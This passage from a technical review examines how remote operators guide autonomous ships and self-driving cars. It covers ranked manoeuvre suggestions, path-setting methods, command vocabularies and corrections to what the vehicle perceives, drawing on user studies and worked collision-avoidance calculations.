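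The two colour schemes also conflict. Red on Huang and colleagues' map means a collision, while red or yellow on Porathe's ferry chart means a breach of the rules. A port turn that clears the other ship by 1.1 miles would be blank on the map and yellow or red on the chart. A control room that used both displays would need to mark collisions and rule breaches differently, perhaps with colour for one and hatching for the other.

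Huang and colleagues did not test how easily operators could read the map. It seems better suited to an operator who already understands the encounter, since it shows courses and speeds but not positions. An operator who has just answered an alarm would probably find it easier to grasp a chart with a few lines and a short list beside it, and the map could open on request.

### What navigators made of ranked suggestions

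Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), from the Finnish marine technology company Wärtsilä, combines a list with lines on a chart. Its primary suggestion appears as a highlighted blue tile at the side of the screen, and a line on the chart shows the suggested route, with a dash for each minute. Clicking the other tiles brings up alternatives. One tile may show only three dots and open further options, such as a turn to port or a full turn to starboard. The "play ahead" function runs any suggestion forward to show where the ships would end up if the others held their course and speed.

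In *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (2022), Weber, Aylward and colleagues tested AIM in a bridge simulator at Chalmers University of Technology with 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them final-year students. Each run had three ships, with one navigator on each, and every navigator did some runs with AIM and some without. Before each run, the navigators wrote down what they planned to do and what they expected the other ships to do.

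In 40 of 55 cases, the navigator had planned the same type of manoeuvre as AIM's primary suggestion. In 17 of these the two were almost identical, while in the other 23 the navigator typically planned to act later and therefore more sharply. This is partly because the researchers had set AIM to respond to any ship that would come within half a mile in the next 24 minutes, and an earlier warning produces a smaller turn. If an operator would normally act earlier or later than the software suggests, the suggestion will look wrong even when the direction is the same.

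The navigators liked AIM, especially its "play ahead" function. It helped them picture how an encounter would unfold, which they found hard, and judge when they could return to their original route. One called AIM a "buddy", and another compared it to a co-pilot. They also thought AIM was blunt because it assessed each ship in relation to their own but did not account for how the other ships would affect one another.

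The navigators' predictions of what other ships would do were right or roughly right in only 67 of 109 cases, even though there were just three ships. This supports Porathe's idea of drawing other ships' possible manoeuvres on the chart as dashed lines, since a "play ahead" that assumes every other ship will hold its course can give false confidence.

Navigators whose plan matched an early suggestion from AIM tended to forgive later mismatches, while those who met a mismatch early on often dismissed the system, and some considered it potentially dangerous. Navigators on stand-on ships, which should hold their course and speed, were puzzled that AIM suggested a manoeuvre at all. Its suggestions for these ships were to hold course for at least 15 minutes and then act if the other ships had not. A label such as "only if the other ship does not give way" would have made this clear.

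These results apply only partly to remote operators. The navigators sat on a simulated bridge with a view outside and had ten minutes to study the traffic before anything happened. They said they would rely on AIM less in busy traffic, where they would rather look at the radar and out of the window, which an operator ashore does not have. From the start, 15 of the 19 navigators also had a positive or very positive attitude to decision support, and none had a negative one.

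### Which options, and in what order

Nobody seems to have established how many alternatives a remote operator should see. Weber and colleagues' figures suggest that the benefit of adding more falls off quickly. AIM's primary suggestion matched the navigator's plan in 73 per cent of cases, its first alternative in 31 per cent and its second in 12 per cent. These percentages overlap because a plan could resemble more than one suggestion. Even so, a third or fourth option would probably have to be quite different from the others to be worth the space. In the crossing, a starboard turn, a reduction in speed and a complete stop would give the operator more choice than starboard turns of 30, 35 and 40 degrees, which are essentially one option.

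The order depends on the designer's criteria. Ranking the manoeuvres in the table above by CPA would put slowing down first. Huang and colleagues' software makes the smallest safe change, with the calculation weighted in favour of turning because mariners usually avoid collisions that way. But the smallest safe change only just clears the margin, and under the COLREGs the change should be substantial and easy for the other ship to notice. For the operator of a give-way ship, a sensible order would put lawful actions that clear the margin comfortably first, then lawful actions that clear it narrowly, and finally actions that break the rules, labelled as such.

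Labelling an option as lawful can be difficult. In one of Weber and colleagues' scenarios, a ship was overtaking another that was 2.9 miles ahead, while a third approached head-on from 12 miles away. Land limited the first ship's room to starboard, and AIM's primary suggestion was to turn to port. This arguably broke the rule that two ships meeting head-on should both turn to starboard, though that rule arguably does not yet apply at 12 miles. The researchers thought the turn might even count as good seamanship, although only one participant had considered it. On Porathe's chart, the line for this turn would have to be either green or yellow, and neither colour would show that its lawfulness is debatable.

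Highlighting one option may also influence the operator's choice. Weber and colleagues judged that AIM had probably influenced the navigator in 11 of the 29 runs with AIM, because the navigator had departed from the original plan and done what AIM suggested. They saw no influence in 16 runs, and two were unclear. Most of the changes may have been small, since navigators completely abandoned their plan in only seven of the 58 runs with and without AIM.

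These figures don't show whether the changes were improvements. They don't isolate the effect of highlighting either, because the researchers counted a match with any of AIM's suggestions, and a navigator might have changed course in response to another ship. A better test would give every operator the same options but vary which one was highlighted, and would sometimes highlight a bad one.

When the operator has only a veto, designers can hardly remove the highlight from the system's choice, because the operator must know what the ship will do if nobody answers. They could still avoid exaggerating it by giving each alternative the same details as the system's choice, including its closest point of approach (CPA) and whether it passes ahead or behind, and by making every option take the same number of clicks. AIM shows its primary suggestion automatically but hides some alternatives behind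 three dots, which makes operators less likely to consider them.

The options should also keep their places while the operator is choosing. AIM keeps producing new suggestions as an encounter develops, and they can differ considerably from the first ones. If the list rearranges just before a click, the operator may command the wrong manoeuvre. The numbers can still update continuously, and an option that becomes unsafe should be crossed out but stay visible.

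### When no listed option is good

When AIM can't find a manoeuvre that meets the limits, it lowers the required CPA until it can suggest one, and notifies the operator. This is better than showing an empty list, but the reduced margin should appear on the option itself, because an operator in a hurry may miss a separate notice.

The software should look for a stronger manoeuvre before it relaxes the margin, because the stronger manoeuvre may be the better option. Suppose that nobody has acted ten minutes into the crossing. A 30-degree turn to starboard now gives a closest point of approach (CPA) of less than 0.4 miles. If the limit is half a mile, the software could offer that turn with a reduced margin, but a 45-degree turn would still meet the limit if the ship could turn instantly.

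Emergency actions should be grouped separately from ordinary alternatives. AIM's further options included a full turn meant for emergencies, but it wasn't labelled as such, and some navigators took it for an ordinary alternative. Others were glad to see it as a way out if everything went wrong. Porathe's ferry panel keeps emergency procedures, such as stopping and hovering, separate from routine ones. *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026) describes an interface with a limited set of commands, including holding, stopping, requesting assistance and approving a recommendation. Two reviewers from the ferry project found the interface's logic understandable. These commands suit a small ferry that can safely wait, but a cargo ship in a traffic lane needs more than the option to stop.

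The operator may also see a possibility that the software has missed. Huang and colleagues' automatic mode simplifies its calculations by treating some of the blank space on the map as unsafe, so in an extreme case it may find no solution where a person can plainly see a gap. The operator can then click on the gap. In Jung's *Sailing with a Ghost Ship* (2017), a master's thesis written with Rolls-Royce Marine, the operator bends the ship's planned path with a control wheel instead of choosing from ready-made options. This allows any route but takes more time and skill than a click.

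Porathe suspects that people who have long since lost their ship-handling skills could not manage full manual control. He suggests letting them enter a heading and speed or drag points on the planned route, for example to get around a group of fishing boats. The software could check the operator's route as it checks its own, and show the closest point of approach (CPA) and any shallow water along the route before the ship begins to turn.

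## How can a remote operator give a road vehicle a different path?

A new path for a car must be specified in more detail than a new course for a ship, because a car has far less room. A ship's operator can order a 30-degree turn and leave the details to the ship, since there is usually open water on both sides of the new course. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, and the only way round an obstacle may lie between a kerb and a row of cones. The operator, the car's software or both can supply the detail.

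### From a command to a steering wheel

Suppose a delivery van has double-parked on a street with a solid centre line, and a driverless taxi has stopped behind it. A remote operator could get the taxi past the van in six ways.

The least demanding method for the operator is to give a single command, such as pressing a button marked "bypass from left", after which the car plans the manoeuvre itself. The screen can instead show two or three paths past an obstacle, and the operator clicks one. The operator can also place waypoints, which the software joins into a path, or draw the whole path with a mouse or stylus. With all four methods, the car usually controls its own speed and brakes for obstacles.

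The operator can instead set the path first and then control the taxi's speed along it. Or the operator can steer with a wheel and control the speed at the same time until the taxi is past the van.

| Method | What the operator specifies | What the car must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete command | The kind of manoeuvre | Plan the path and speed, avoid collisions |
| Offered paths | Which path to take | Propose usable paths, set the speed, avoid collisions |
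| Waypoints | Points along the path | Join the points, set the speed, avoid collisions |
| Drawing | The whole line | Follow the line, set the speed, avoid collisions |
| Path, then speed | The path, then the speed along it | Follow the path |
| Steering | Steering and speed, continuously | Carry out the inputs |

Researchers use "trajectory guidance" to mean either drawing a line or specifying a path together with its speeds, so two results under that name may concern different methods.

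When operators make up their own path, the software has to check that the car can drive it. A simple model treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel:

turning radius = wheelbase / tan(steering angle)

A car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a maximum steering angle of 35 degrees cannot follow a curve with a radius of less than 4 metres. The software can mark any tighter curve as impossible before the car sets off.

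Communication delay is mainly a problem when the operator steers remotely, because each correction reaches the car after the error has grown. If the car instead follows a stored path, delay can only make it start late, and it can still follow the path to a stop if the link fails.

### A vocabulary of commands

Buttons are useful only if they cover the problems that cars meet. To identify these problems, Tener and Lanir (2023), in *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 14 experts. The experts described problems ranging from fallen objects and broken traffic lights to police officers directing traffic. Tener and Lanir then drafted a list of nearly 40 commands.

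In *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tener and Lanir (2024) showed 17 participants, most of them experienced teleoperators, simulations of nine difficult scenes, such as a tree across the road or a junction full of traffic. They described a tenth scene, a flat tyre, in words. The participants said which commands they would use in each scene, and the researchers kept those that came up at least three times.

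The study was meant to find commands that would make manual control unnecessary in most scenes. Yet participants suggested "take manual control" most often, 72 times, or in about 40% of possible cases if nobody named it twice for one scene. They suggested "continue" 51 times, "reroute" 45, "pull over" 41 and "overtake" or "bypass" 39. They suggested plotting a new route 17 times and pointing to a single spot for the car to drive to 4 times. Habit may explain part of this, since many of them had learned on military vehicles with a steering wheel and pedals.

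Seven participants later looked at screens based on the commands. Five were reluctant to tell a car to "continue" when a tree blocked the road, and five preferred manual control for joining heavy traffic. It was also unclear whether "progress slowly" meant that the car would creep forward until told to stop or move a fixed distance. One participant proposed steps of half a metre, and another suggestion was to keep the car moving while the operator holds the button. The fixed step seems safer over a slow link, because a car at walking pace would roll on for about 35 centimetres after the operator let go of the button if the signal took a quarter of a second to arrive.

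Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, turned the commands into a prototype tablet interface of 175 linked screens. One tab shows commands suited to the problem the car has detected, and another lists every command in case the car has identified the wrong problem. Operators can also plot a route point by point or accept one that the software suggests. Fourteen people, 12 of them with extensive experience of remote operation, clicked through three scenes over a video call while thinking aloud.

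They gave the prototype an average usability score of 2.8, where 1 is best and 7 is worst, almost exactly the benchmark from 21 earlier studies of other systems. The information on the screens scored 3.5, somewhat worse than its benchmark of 3.0. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated the interface 0.89 for usefulness and 1.05 for satisfaction. All but one thought commands were a realistic and desirable way to guide a car. One estimated that commands would work in seven cases out of ten and the rest would still need manual driving.

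These opinions are based on a mock-up. Participants could click only on predefined spots, so they could not plot a route freely, and the prototype had almost no error handling. Nobody measured how quickly or safely they solved the problems. Tener and Lanir also point out that after pressing a button, an operator must still watch the car carry out the command, which could use up much of the time saved.

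### Choosing, clicking and drawing

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) did measure performance in *Introducing ROADS*. Their 23 participants were aged 18 to 28, had no experience of remote control and played video games for an average of 13 hours a week. On a single monitor, they guided simulated cars through motorway road works by choosing among offered paths, clicking waypoints or drawing with a mouse. Between one and four cars needed help at once, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through. Each participant tried all 12 combinations of method and number of cars, handling 30 requests for help in total.

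The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, but the software did not check whether the path a participant entered led out of the road works. Each car had to cover 600 metres and started with a path for the first 200. The offered paths reached up to 185 metres ahead, so three choices were enough for the remaining 400 metres. Without zooming out, a participant needed at least seven inputs with waypoints and ten with drawing. Four cars therefore required at least 12 inputs with offered paths, 28 with waypoints or 40 with drawing in two minutes.

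| | Offered paths | Waypoints | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per input with four cars, without zooming | 10 s | 4.3 s | 3 s |
| Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) | 6.06 | 7.95 | 9.74 |
| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Lane deviation, summed over time | 290 | 471 | 570 |
| Lane deviation, summed over distance | 96 | 132 | 130 |

Participants missed more requests as the number of cars rose, and the increase was steepest with drawing, especially with four cars. Neglect time, which is how long a stopped car waits before the operator attends to it, was shortest with offered paths and longest with drawing, regardless of how many cars requested help. Method had a statistically significant effect on both missed requests and neglect time (p < 0.001). The number of inputs probably explains much of this, since an operator who must draw a new segment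 every three seconds has little time to look at the other cars.

Lane deviation, the distance between the car and the middle of the nearest lane, is harder to interpret. The first measure adds up the deviation ten times a second, so a car that takes longer gets a higher total even if it drives just as accurately. When the researchers averaged by distance travelled instead, waypoints and drawing were almost equal. Offered paths still did better, but the software had laid them along the lanes, so their score mainly reflects how well the software drew them. The difference is also small. If the sums cover the full 600 metres, cars averaged about 16 centimetres from the middle of a lane with offered paths and 22 with the other methods.

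Offered paths were almost certainly the most satisfying method, although the paper's abstract says they led to "lower satisfaction". The results section gives average satisfaction scores of −1.20 for offered paths, −0.52 for waypoints and −0.01 for drawing, with lower scores being better. This questionnaire normally runs from −2 for unsatisfying to +2 for satisfying, as in Tener and Lanir's study. The reversed reading is almost certainly right here, because participants also ranked offered paths first and drawing last when asked directly. The error in the abstract probably came from misreading a low score as a poor result.

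The same mistake seems to explain the paper's claim that participants were most satisfied with two requests at a time. One request scored −0.86 and two scored 0.47, so if lower is better, participants were less satisfied with two. The order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size, because on the reversed scale all three methods score as more useless than useful, which is hard to reconcile with a usability score of 82.5.

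Colley and colleagues left out communication delay to isolate the differences between the methods. Delay probably wouldn't have changed the ranking much, since the cars drove themselves along each path, but it would have made every correction slower. They call their results a best case because the participants were young and rested and the study used only one kind of road.

The study also did not test what operators do when every offered path is bad, because the menu always included at least one good path. Participants could hold down a key to see three paths for reversing, but one participant still asked for an option to drive backwards. A fallback hidden behind a key may therefore not help an operator under pressure.

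### Setting the path before the speed

None of these participants had to control speed. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024) had operators control both path and speed, using a one-tenth-scale car on a track about 30 metres long. Seven people with experience of remote control each drove a lap in three ways. With a steering wheel, they controlled direction and speed together. With a mouse and keyboard, they clicked waypoints on a map and then set the speed with keys. With a touchscreen, they placed waypoints with a stylus and set the speed with physical buttons.

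In the two waypoint versions, the software joined the points with a smooth curve and coloured it red wherever it was too tight for the car. Operators could drag points to new positions and display a simulation of the path the car would actually take.

| | Steering wheel | Mouse and keyboard | Touchscreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time for a lap | 80 s | 101 s | 111 s |
| Mental demand (average, lower is better) | 52.9 | 35.7 | 37.1 |
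| Frustration (average, lower is better) | 22.9 | 8.6 | 14.7 |
| Place in overall preference | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Steering was clearly faster, but participants preferred to set the path first with waypoints. At the car's top speed of 0.35 metres per second, 30 metres takes about 86 seconds, so participants can hardly have slowed down while steering. Using waypoints took 20 to 30 seconds longer, presumably mostly because participants had to place the points. That delay is acceptable when the car is already stopped behind a van, but not when it is waiting for a gap in traffic.

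The preference is less certain than the time difference. The wheel had speed buttons instead of pedals, and participants complained that the buttons were hard to reach in corners, which led to mistakes. Ordinary pedals might have made steering more popular. The participants also used a mouse every day at work. Wolf and colleagues call the workload difference between the wheel and the mouse significant, but the p-value they print, 0.2033, is not significant and may be a misprint.

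No participant hit anything, but the track was wide and nothing else on it moved, so the study does not show which method is safest. The comments point to a weakness of waypoints, because participants disagreed about whether they could plan further points while watching the car. The researchers suggest fixing the length of the path once the car starts to move. It would then be safer to stop the car before extending the path.

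The interfaces that the robotaxi companies Cruise, Motional and Zoox had shown publicly also used waypoints, according to Wolf and colleagues. Cruise let its operators attach a condition to a path, such as waiting for nearby objects to clear or for a traffic light to turn green. This is useful because the operator can choose where the car goes and leave the exact timing to the car, which detects traffic without delay.

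### Matching the method to the problem

The experiments each tested one kind of scene, but the best method probably depends on why the car has stopped. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) reports how eight experts from research and industry rated six methods in five scenes. The methods were waypoints, offered paths, ordinary steering, "shared control" (steering with software that corrects dangerous inputs), specifying a full trajectory, and correcting what the car has detected. The experts watched videos of each scene but did not use the methods themselves.

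| Why the car has stopped | Steering | Shared control | Trajectory | Waypoints | Offered paths | Correcting detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It detects an object that isn't there | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Road works are missing from its map | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| It gives way to a parked car at a junction | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| A double-parked car blocks its lane | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
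| It finds no gap for a left turn | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

(1 is the best rank. Some methods tied.)

Offering the operator paths worked well when the obstacle was easy to see and stationary. Steering did well when the car had to find a gap in moving traffic, because the operator can change course at any moment. Shared control came last for the imaginary object, presumably because its collision avoidance would brake for that object too.

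For road works, the experts ranked offered paths behind waypoints, but participants in the ROADS study did much better with offered paths. The most likely explanation is a difference in the quality of the paths offered. The car in the experts' scene could not detect the lanes, so it would have struggled to propose good paths, while the simulation in the ROADS study supplied good paths throughout. Offered paths therefore seem to be the better method for road works only if the car can interpret the road layout well enough to propose good ones.

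The experts' views on speed warrant more caution. They expected ordinary steering to take longer than any other method, but Wolf and colleagues measured it as the fastest of the three methods they tested. The experts counted the whole session, from the request appearing on the screen to the operator disconnecting, and assumed that the operator could disconnect as soon as they had chosen a path. Disconnecting then would save time only if nobody had to watch the car afterwards.

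The experts ranked shared control first overall because it works in many situations. Brecht and colleagues recommend combining it with offered paths and corrections to detection. They leave out waypoints because these address much the same problems as offered paths and scored worse on four of the five measures. Colley and colleagues instead recommend offered paths, with waypoints as the backup.

Waypoints and steering are both reasonable backups, for different failures. If the scene is static and the menu's options are poor, waypoints let the operator specify a better path without steering over a delayed link. If traffic keeps moving, a path may be out of date before the operator has finished placing it, and steering is more flexible. But delay also does the most harm in moving traffic, because an operator who steers into a gap is relying on an old picture of it. A path with a condition attached,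 such as "turn left when there is a gap of eight seconds", might work better than either, though none of these studies tested one.

Discrete commands suit the simplest cases, such as telling the car to wait, pull over or pass an obstacle on the left. If there are two ways past on the left, an offered path is clearer because the operator can see exactly where the car will go. Present evidence gives little support for drawing a path. However, the ROADS participants drew with a mouse. A stylus might be more precise, but Wolf and colleagues used one only for placing points.

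### When the menu has no good path

Automated cars request help when their software can't handle a situation, and the same software usually generates the paths the operator chooses from. Brecht and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,629 disengagements (occasions when a test car's automation switched off) reported in California between December 2020 and November 2021. Path planning caused 669 of them, about a quarter. When a car needs help with path planning, its software may have no path to offer the operator, unless it has found one and only lacks permission to use it.

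It can still be worth showing the menu first. Let q be the chance that it contains a good path, m the time an operator needs to judge it, and w the time needed to place waypoints. Starting with the menu takes m + (1 − q) × w on average, while going straight to waypoints takes w. The menu saves time when

q > m / w

If an operator takes 10 seconds to judge a menu of paths and 30 seconds to place waypoints, checking the menu first saves time on average as long as it contains a good path more than a third of the time. If it contains one 70% of the time, the average falls from 30 seconds to 19.

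This assumes that operators notice when every path on the menu is bad and reject them all. They may instead pick the least bad path, particularly if other cars are waiting and setting waypoints is slow. Researchers could test this by repeating the ROADS study with some menus in which every path leads into the cones or out of the road works on the wrong side, and measuring how many participants switch to waypoints and how long they take.

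The interface can make rejection easier with a "none of these" button next to the offered paths. It also helps if the operator can edit a path instead of drawing a new one. One of Tener and Lanir's teleoperators suggested that the car divide its proposed route into sections so that the operator could change just one. If a path is good except for the last 20 metres, moving two points is much quicker than placing ten.

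The second method should also not rely on whatever made the first one fail. Errors in localisation, the car's estimate of its own position, caused 294 of the Californian disengagements. If the estimate is a metre too far to the left, a path that the operator clicks on the map will be a metre out on the road, more than the 80 centimetres the car has to spare. Paths offered to the operator would have the same error. An operator steering by camera does not need the map, so a service whose cars can lose their position needs either remote driving at low speed or someone who can go to the car.

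## How does new information change what the system decides?

An operator who draws a new path for a car replaces the automation's output but does not change the information behind it. If the software has mistaken steam for a solid object, it will make the same mistake again after the operator has guided the car round the steam. The operator can instead correct the information and let the planner find a new answer. On a vessel, for example, the operator could tell the system that another ship will slow down, rather than ordering a turn to port.

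Porathe proposes a quick way for a ship's operator to enter such a correction. When another vessel calls an autonomous ship by radio, the ship can answer automatically or relay the call to the control room. The operator's chart already shows the other vessel's possible routes as dashed lines. If the call makes clear which route the vessel will take, the operator clicks that line to change the basis for the automation's decision. Porathe gives the idea one sentence and does not describe what happens next. Presumably the software replaces its prediction for that vessel, recalculates every manoeuvre open to the operator's own ship and chooses again.

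Feiler and Diermeyer, in *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle*, give a reason to prefer correcting what a car perceives on the road. A planner normally searches all the free space around the car, so if it misses a way through, the fault probably lies in what the car has detected. They also doubt that a car that needed help will be able to continue alone after following an operator's path. The argument works well for phantom obstacles, but not for the many disengagements in California caused by path planning itself.

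### The crossing after a radio call

In the crossing example, own ship is heading north at 12 knots, on course to collide with a ship heading west at the same speed. Suppose the other ship's officer calls to say it is slowing to 4 knots. If own ship holds its course and speed, the relative velocity **v** becomes (−4, −12), so **r** · **v** = −48 and |**v**|² = 160. The time to CPA is 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, and the ships will then be 1.9 nautical miles apart.

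| Own ship's action | CPA if the other ship keeps to 12 knots | CPA if it slows to 4 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0 (collision) | 1.9 nautical miles, passing ahead |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 1.1, passing behind | 0.08, passing just ahead |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.3, passing behind | 0.8, passing ahead |
| Turn 30° to port | 1.1, passing ahead | 3.5, passing ahead |
| Turn 60° to starboard | 2.1, passing behind | 1.6, passing behind |

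After the call, the 30-degree starboard turn goes from a sensible choice to the worst one. It was meant to take own ship behind a fast-moving ship, but at 4 knots that ship will not have cleared the water in time. The CPA is now 0.08 nautical miles, or about 150 metres, which is less than the length of many cargo ships. An operator who clicks an old list entry that reads "pass behind at 1.1 nautical miles" would order a near-collision. The software must withdraw the whole list as soon as the prediction changes and offer no options until it has recalculated them all.

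Slowing to 6 knots is dangerous in a less obvious way. It appears safe in both columns, but own ship passes behind the other ship in one and ahead of it in the other, so they must collide if the other ship's speed is at some point in between, which here is 6 knots. For the 30-degree starboard turn, the collision speed is 4.4 knots. The 60-degree turn passes behind in both cases, and would clear the other ship by 1.1 miles even if that ship stopped dead. When a report is doubtful, the software could favour options that work whether or not the report is true, but it also has to test the speeds in between.

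These figures assume that the other ship slows instantly. If it loses speed evenly over ten minutes, holding course gives 1.3 miles, the 30-degree turn gives 0.4, and slowing to 6 knots gives less than 0.3. "Slowing to 4 knots" is therefore incomplete without a time, and the operator may need to ask for one.

Porathe's proposal also has a gap in this example. Lines on a chart do not show speed, so the operator cannot indicate a change in speed by clicking a route. The operator would need a speed box beside the line or a separate "slows down" option for the other ship.

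Software that relied on the COLREGs alone would probably not have predicted this change, because the other ship is the stand-on vessel and should keep its course and speed. Mahipala, Tengesdal and colleagues (2025) combine the rules with grounding hazards and planned routes to predict where other ships will go in *Design and Validation of an Intention-Aware Probabilistic Framework for Trajectory Prediction*. Such a predictor could supply the dashed lines for an operator to click, but it may still miss an unexpected decision by another ship's crew.

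### Correcting what a car detects

The most direct counterpart on the road is perception modification, in which the operator corrects what the car has detected. Feiler and Diermeyer designed it for cars that stop for phantom obstacles or for harmless things such as packaging or steam from a drain cover. They argue that such stops will persist. Detection software gives each possible object a confidence score and ignores those below a threshold. Lowering the threshold means the software misses fewer real objects but detects more phantoms. Because a missed object can cause a crash, designers have to accept some phantoms.

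The operator sees live video around a three-dimensional picture of the car's detections and its planned path. The correction then takes four steps:

1. The operator clicks points on the ground to outline an area that the car can drive through.
2. The software marks every detection inside that area as "ignored".
3. The planner calculates a new path, which appears on the operator's screen while the car stays where it is.
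4. The operator confirms by switching from "planning" to "driving" mode, and the car sets off.

The operator's correction has to reach two records of the car's surroundings, a list of objects and a grid of small cells each marked free or occupied. If both records show an object that isn't there and the operator's entry removes it only from the list, the car will not move.

The car still detects and avoids obstacles outside the marked area, but the operator is responsible for anything inside it. If a pedestrian walks into the area, the car may ignore them too, so the operator must watch and withdraw the correction in time. Feiler and Diermeyer therefore want a speed limit, although they give no figure. Suppose the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, the link adds half a second, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car would stop within about 6 metres at 10 km/h, but would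 need more than 22 metres at 30 km/h. A safer design would apply the "ignored" label only to the phantom object, so that anything new in the area still stops the car.

Feiler and Diermeyer tested the concept in a simulator. In some tests the phantom was in the list, the grid or both, and in one it stood a metre in front of a real object. The operator got the car moving again after unnecessary stops and recognised the justified ones. This shows that the method can work, but the simulated car could only drive straight ahead, and Feiler and Diermeyer did not measure workload. Kerbl and Diermeyer have since extended the concept in *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely* (2026).

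Nick and colleagues compared a simpler version of perception modification, in which the operator labels an obstacle "free", "static object" or "dynamic object", with drawing a path and setting waypoints. Eighteen people aged 19 to 35 watched recordings of six real traffic scenes and resolved each scene with all three methods. Perception modification took 28 seconds on average, against 34 for drawing and 36 for waypoints, but these differences could be due to chance. Its workload was significantly lower, at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 21, compared with 6.9 for drawing and 6.2 for waypoints.

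Pressing one of three buttons takes much less than 28 seconds, so participants probably spent most of that time working out what they were looking at. A faster input method can save only the few remaining seconds. The results also omit how often participants chose the right label, which matters most for a correction. No car acted on their answers, so a wrong label had no consequences.

Operators can also correct the system's prediction of what an object will do. Brecht and colleagues mention that perception modification could extend to the car's map, the drivable space and the predicted movement of objects. Changing a predicted movement is the closest parallel to clicking another ship's route. In their scene of a car giving way to a parked vehicle at a junction, for example, the operator could indicate that the parked vehicle is not about to move.

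### Changing the planner's limits

Sometimes a car detects everything correctly but cannot continue because every path would break one of its limits. In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025) let the operator change those limits. Their system uses an arbitration graph, which is a tree of driving behaviours such as following a lane. Each behaviour has a condition for when it applies, and the software chooses among those that do. The researchers added teleoperation as the highest-priority behaviour and left the existing planner unchanged.

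Their planner keeps the car between a left and a right limit and short of a stopping point. If R is half the car's width and the offset is how far its centre lies to the left of the middle of the lane, then

right limit + R ≤ offset ≤ left limit − R

Suppose a concrete barrier has fallen off a lorry and leaves only the right-hand 1.5 metres of a 3.5-metre lane free. Measured from the lane centre, the free space runs from −1.75 to −0.25 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide would need an offset of at least −0.80 and at most −1.20, which is impossible. If the operator adds a metre of the hard shoulder, the right limit moves to −2.75, and the planner can choose any offset between −1.80 and −1.20, a 60-centimetre range.

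Le Large and colleagues simulated a barrier like this one, with solid lines on both sides of the lane, and also a smoking manhole cover that the car took for an obstacle. The manhole run went as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The car stops in front of the smoke |
| 31 s | After 25 seconds at a standstill, it requests help |
| 57 s | The operator moves the stopping point beyond the manhole, and the planner proposes a trajectory |
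| 61 s | The operator approves it, and the car drives on while the operator watches |
| 78 s | The operator hands control back |

If the operator rejects the proposal, the car does not move and the operator adjusts the limits again. During the drive, the operator's screen keeps sending the approval to guard against a broken connection. The operator can stop the car at any time. The new limits expire when the operator hands back control.

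These timings come from a demonstration, and no user study has been done yet, so they can't be used to predict how long an ordinary operator would take. The designers chose the 25-second wait and suggest a longer one near traffic lights or in a jam, where standing still is normal. The manhole case shows that "changing a limit" can mean switching off a safety check, since the approved trajectory ran through what the car had detected as an obstacle.

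In *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023), Majstorović and Diermeyer reverse the order by having the software work out which of its limits it could relax and offer several paths, each labelled with the change it requires. The operator only has to judge whether a change, such as crossing a solid line, is acceptable. This seems easier than drawing on the hard shoulder, though the right path may not be among those offered. The researchers had tried the method only in fairly simple scenes and planned to test it with users later.

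Waymo's cars can send a remote operator a question, such as the company's own example of which lane a set of cones is meant to close. The operator's answer gives the car's planner new information. But when the operator confirms that the car may cross at a dead traffic light, the answer only approves a manoeuvre the car has already chosen.

The software can reject a remote operator's answer, but this protects the car only when its sensors can show that the answer is wrong. At a road work site, the cameras can show where the cones stand but may not show what the road crew meant by them, which is why the car's software requests help. The software is therefore least able to detect wrong answers to the questions it sends. A Waymo car has acted on a wrong human answer about a school bus.

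### One false entry, many plans

The main advantage of a correction is that the automation keeps working. When an operator reports that another ship will slow down, the software still checks its new plan against the shoal, the fishing boats and the ship's own turning circle. An operator who orders a turn may have considered none of these, and the omission will go unnoticed unless the software checks the order too. Corrections also suit a slow link, because the operator sends one fact instead of a stream of commands.

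The disadvantage is that incorrect information affects every plan until somebody removes it, whereas a wrong order spoils only one manoeuvre. If the planner recalculates every ten seconds, a false speed entered 18 minutes before the closest point of approach affects about 108 plans. These plans will be consistent with one another, which may make them look reliable.

A false entry can also suppress the alarm. If the operator enters 4 knots for the other ship but it continues at 12, the screen shows a safe closest point of approach (CPA) of 1.9 miles while the ships are heading for a collision. The software should therefore calculate a second CPA from the other ship's measured course and speed, and sound the alarm if that CPA becomes too small. This would cause some unnecessary alarms while a ship is still slowing down, which is a minor drawback.

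### How far to trust a report

The operator may mistake which ship a radio call comes from, or mishear "four" as "fourteen". The officer may also change his mind. An interface can reduce the first two risks by showing the ship's name and the new speed for the operator to read back before confirming.

Ships could avoid much of this by exchanging routes digitally, which *Safety of autonomous shipping* suggests as a way to keep them out of close encounters. In *Collision Avoidance for autonomous ships (MASS)*, Porathe also describes route exchange as a way to learn other ships' intentions. He adds that operators ashore should be able to see what the automation assumes about those ships' routes. Exchanging routes digitally prevents mishearing, but a ship may still depart from the route it shared.

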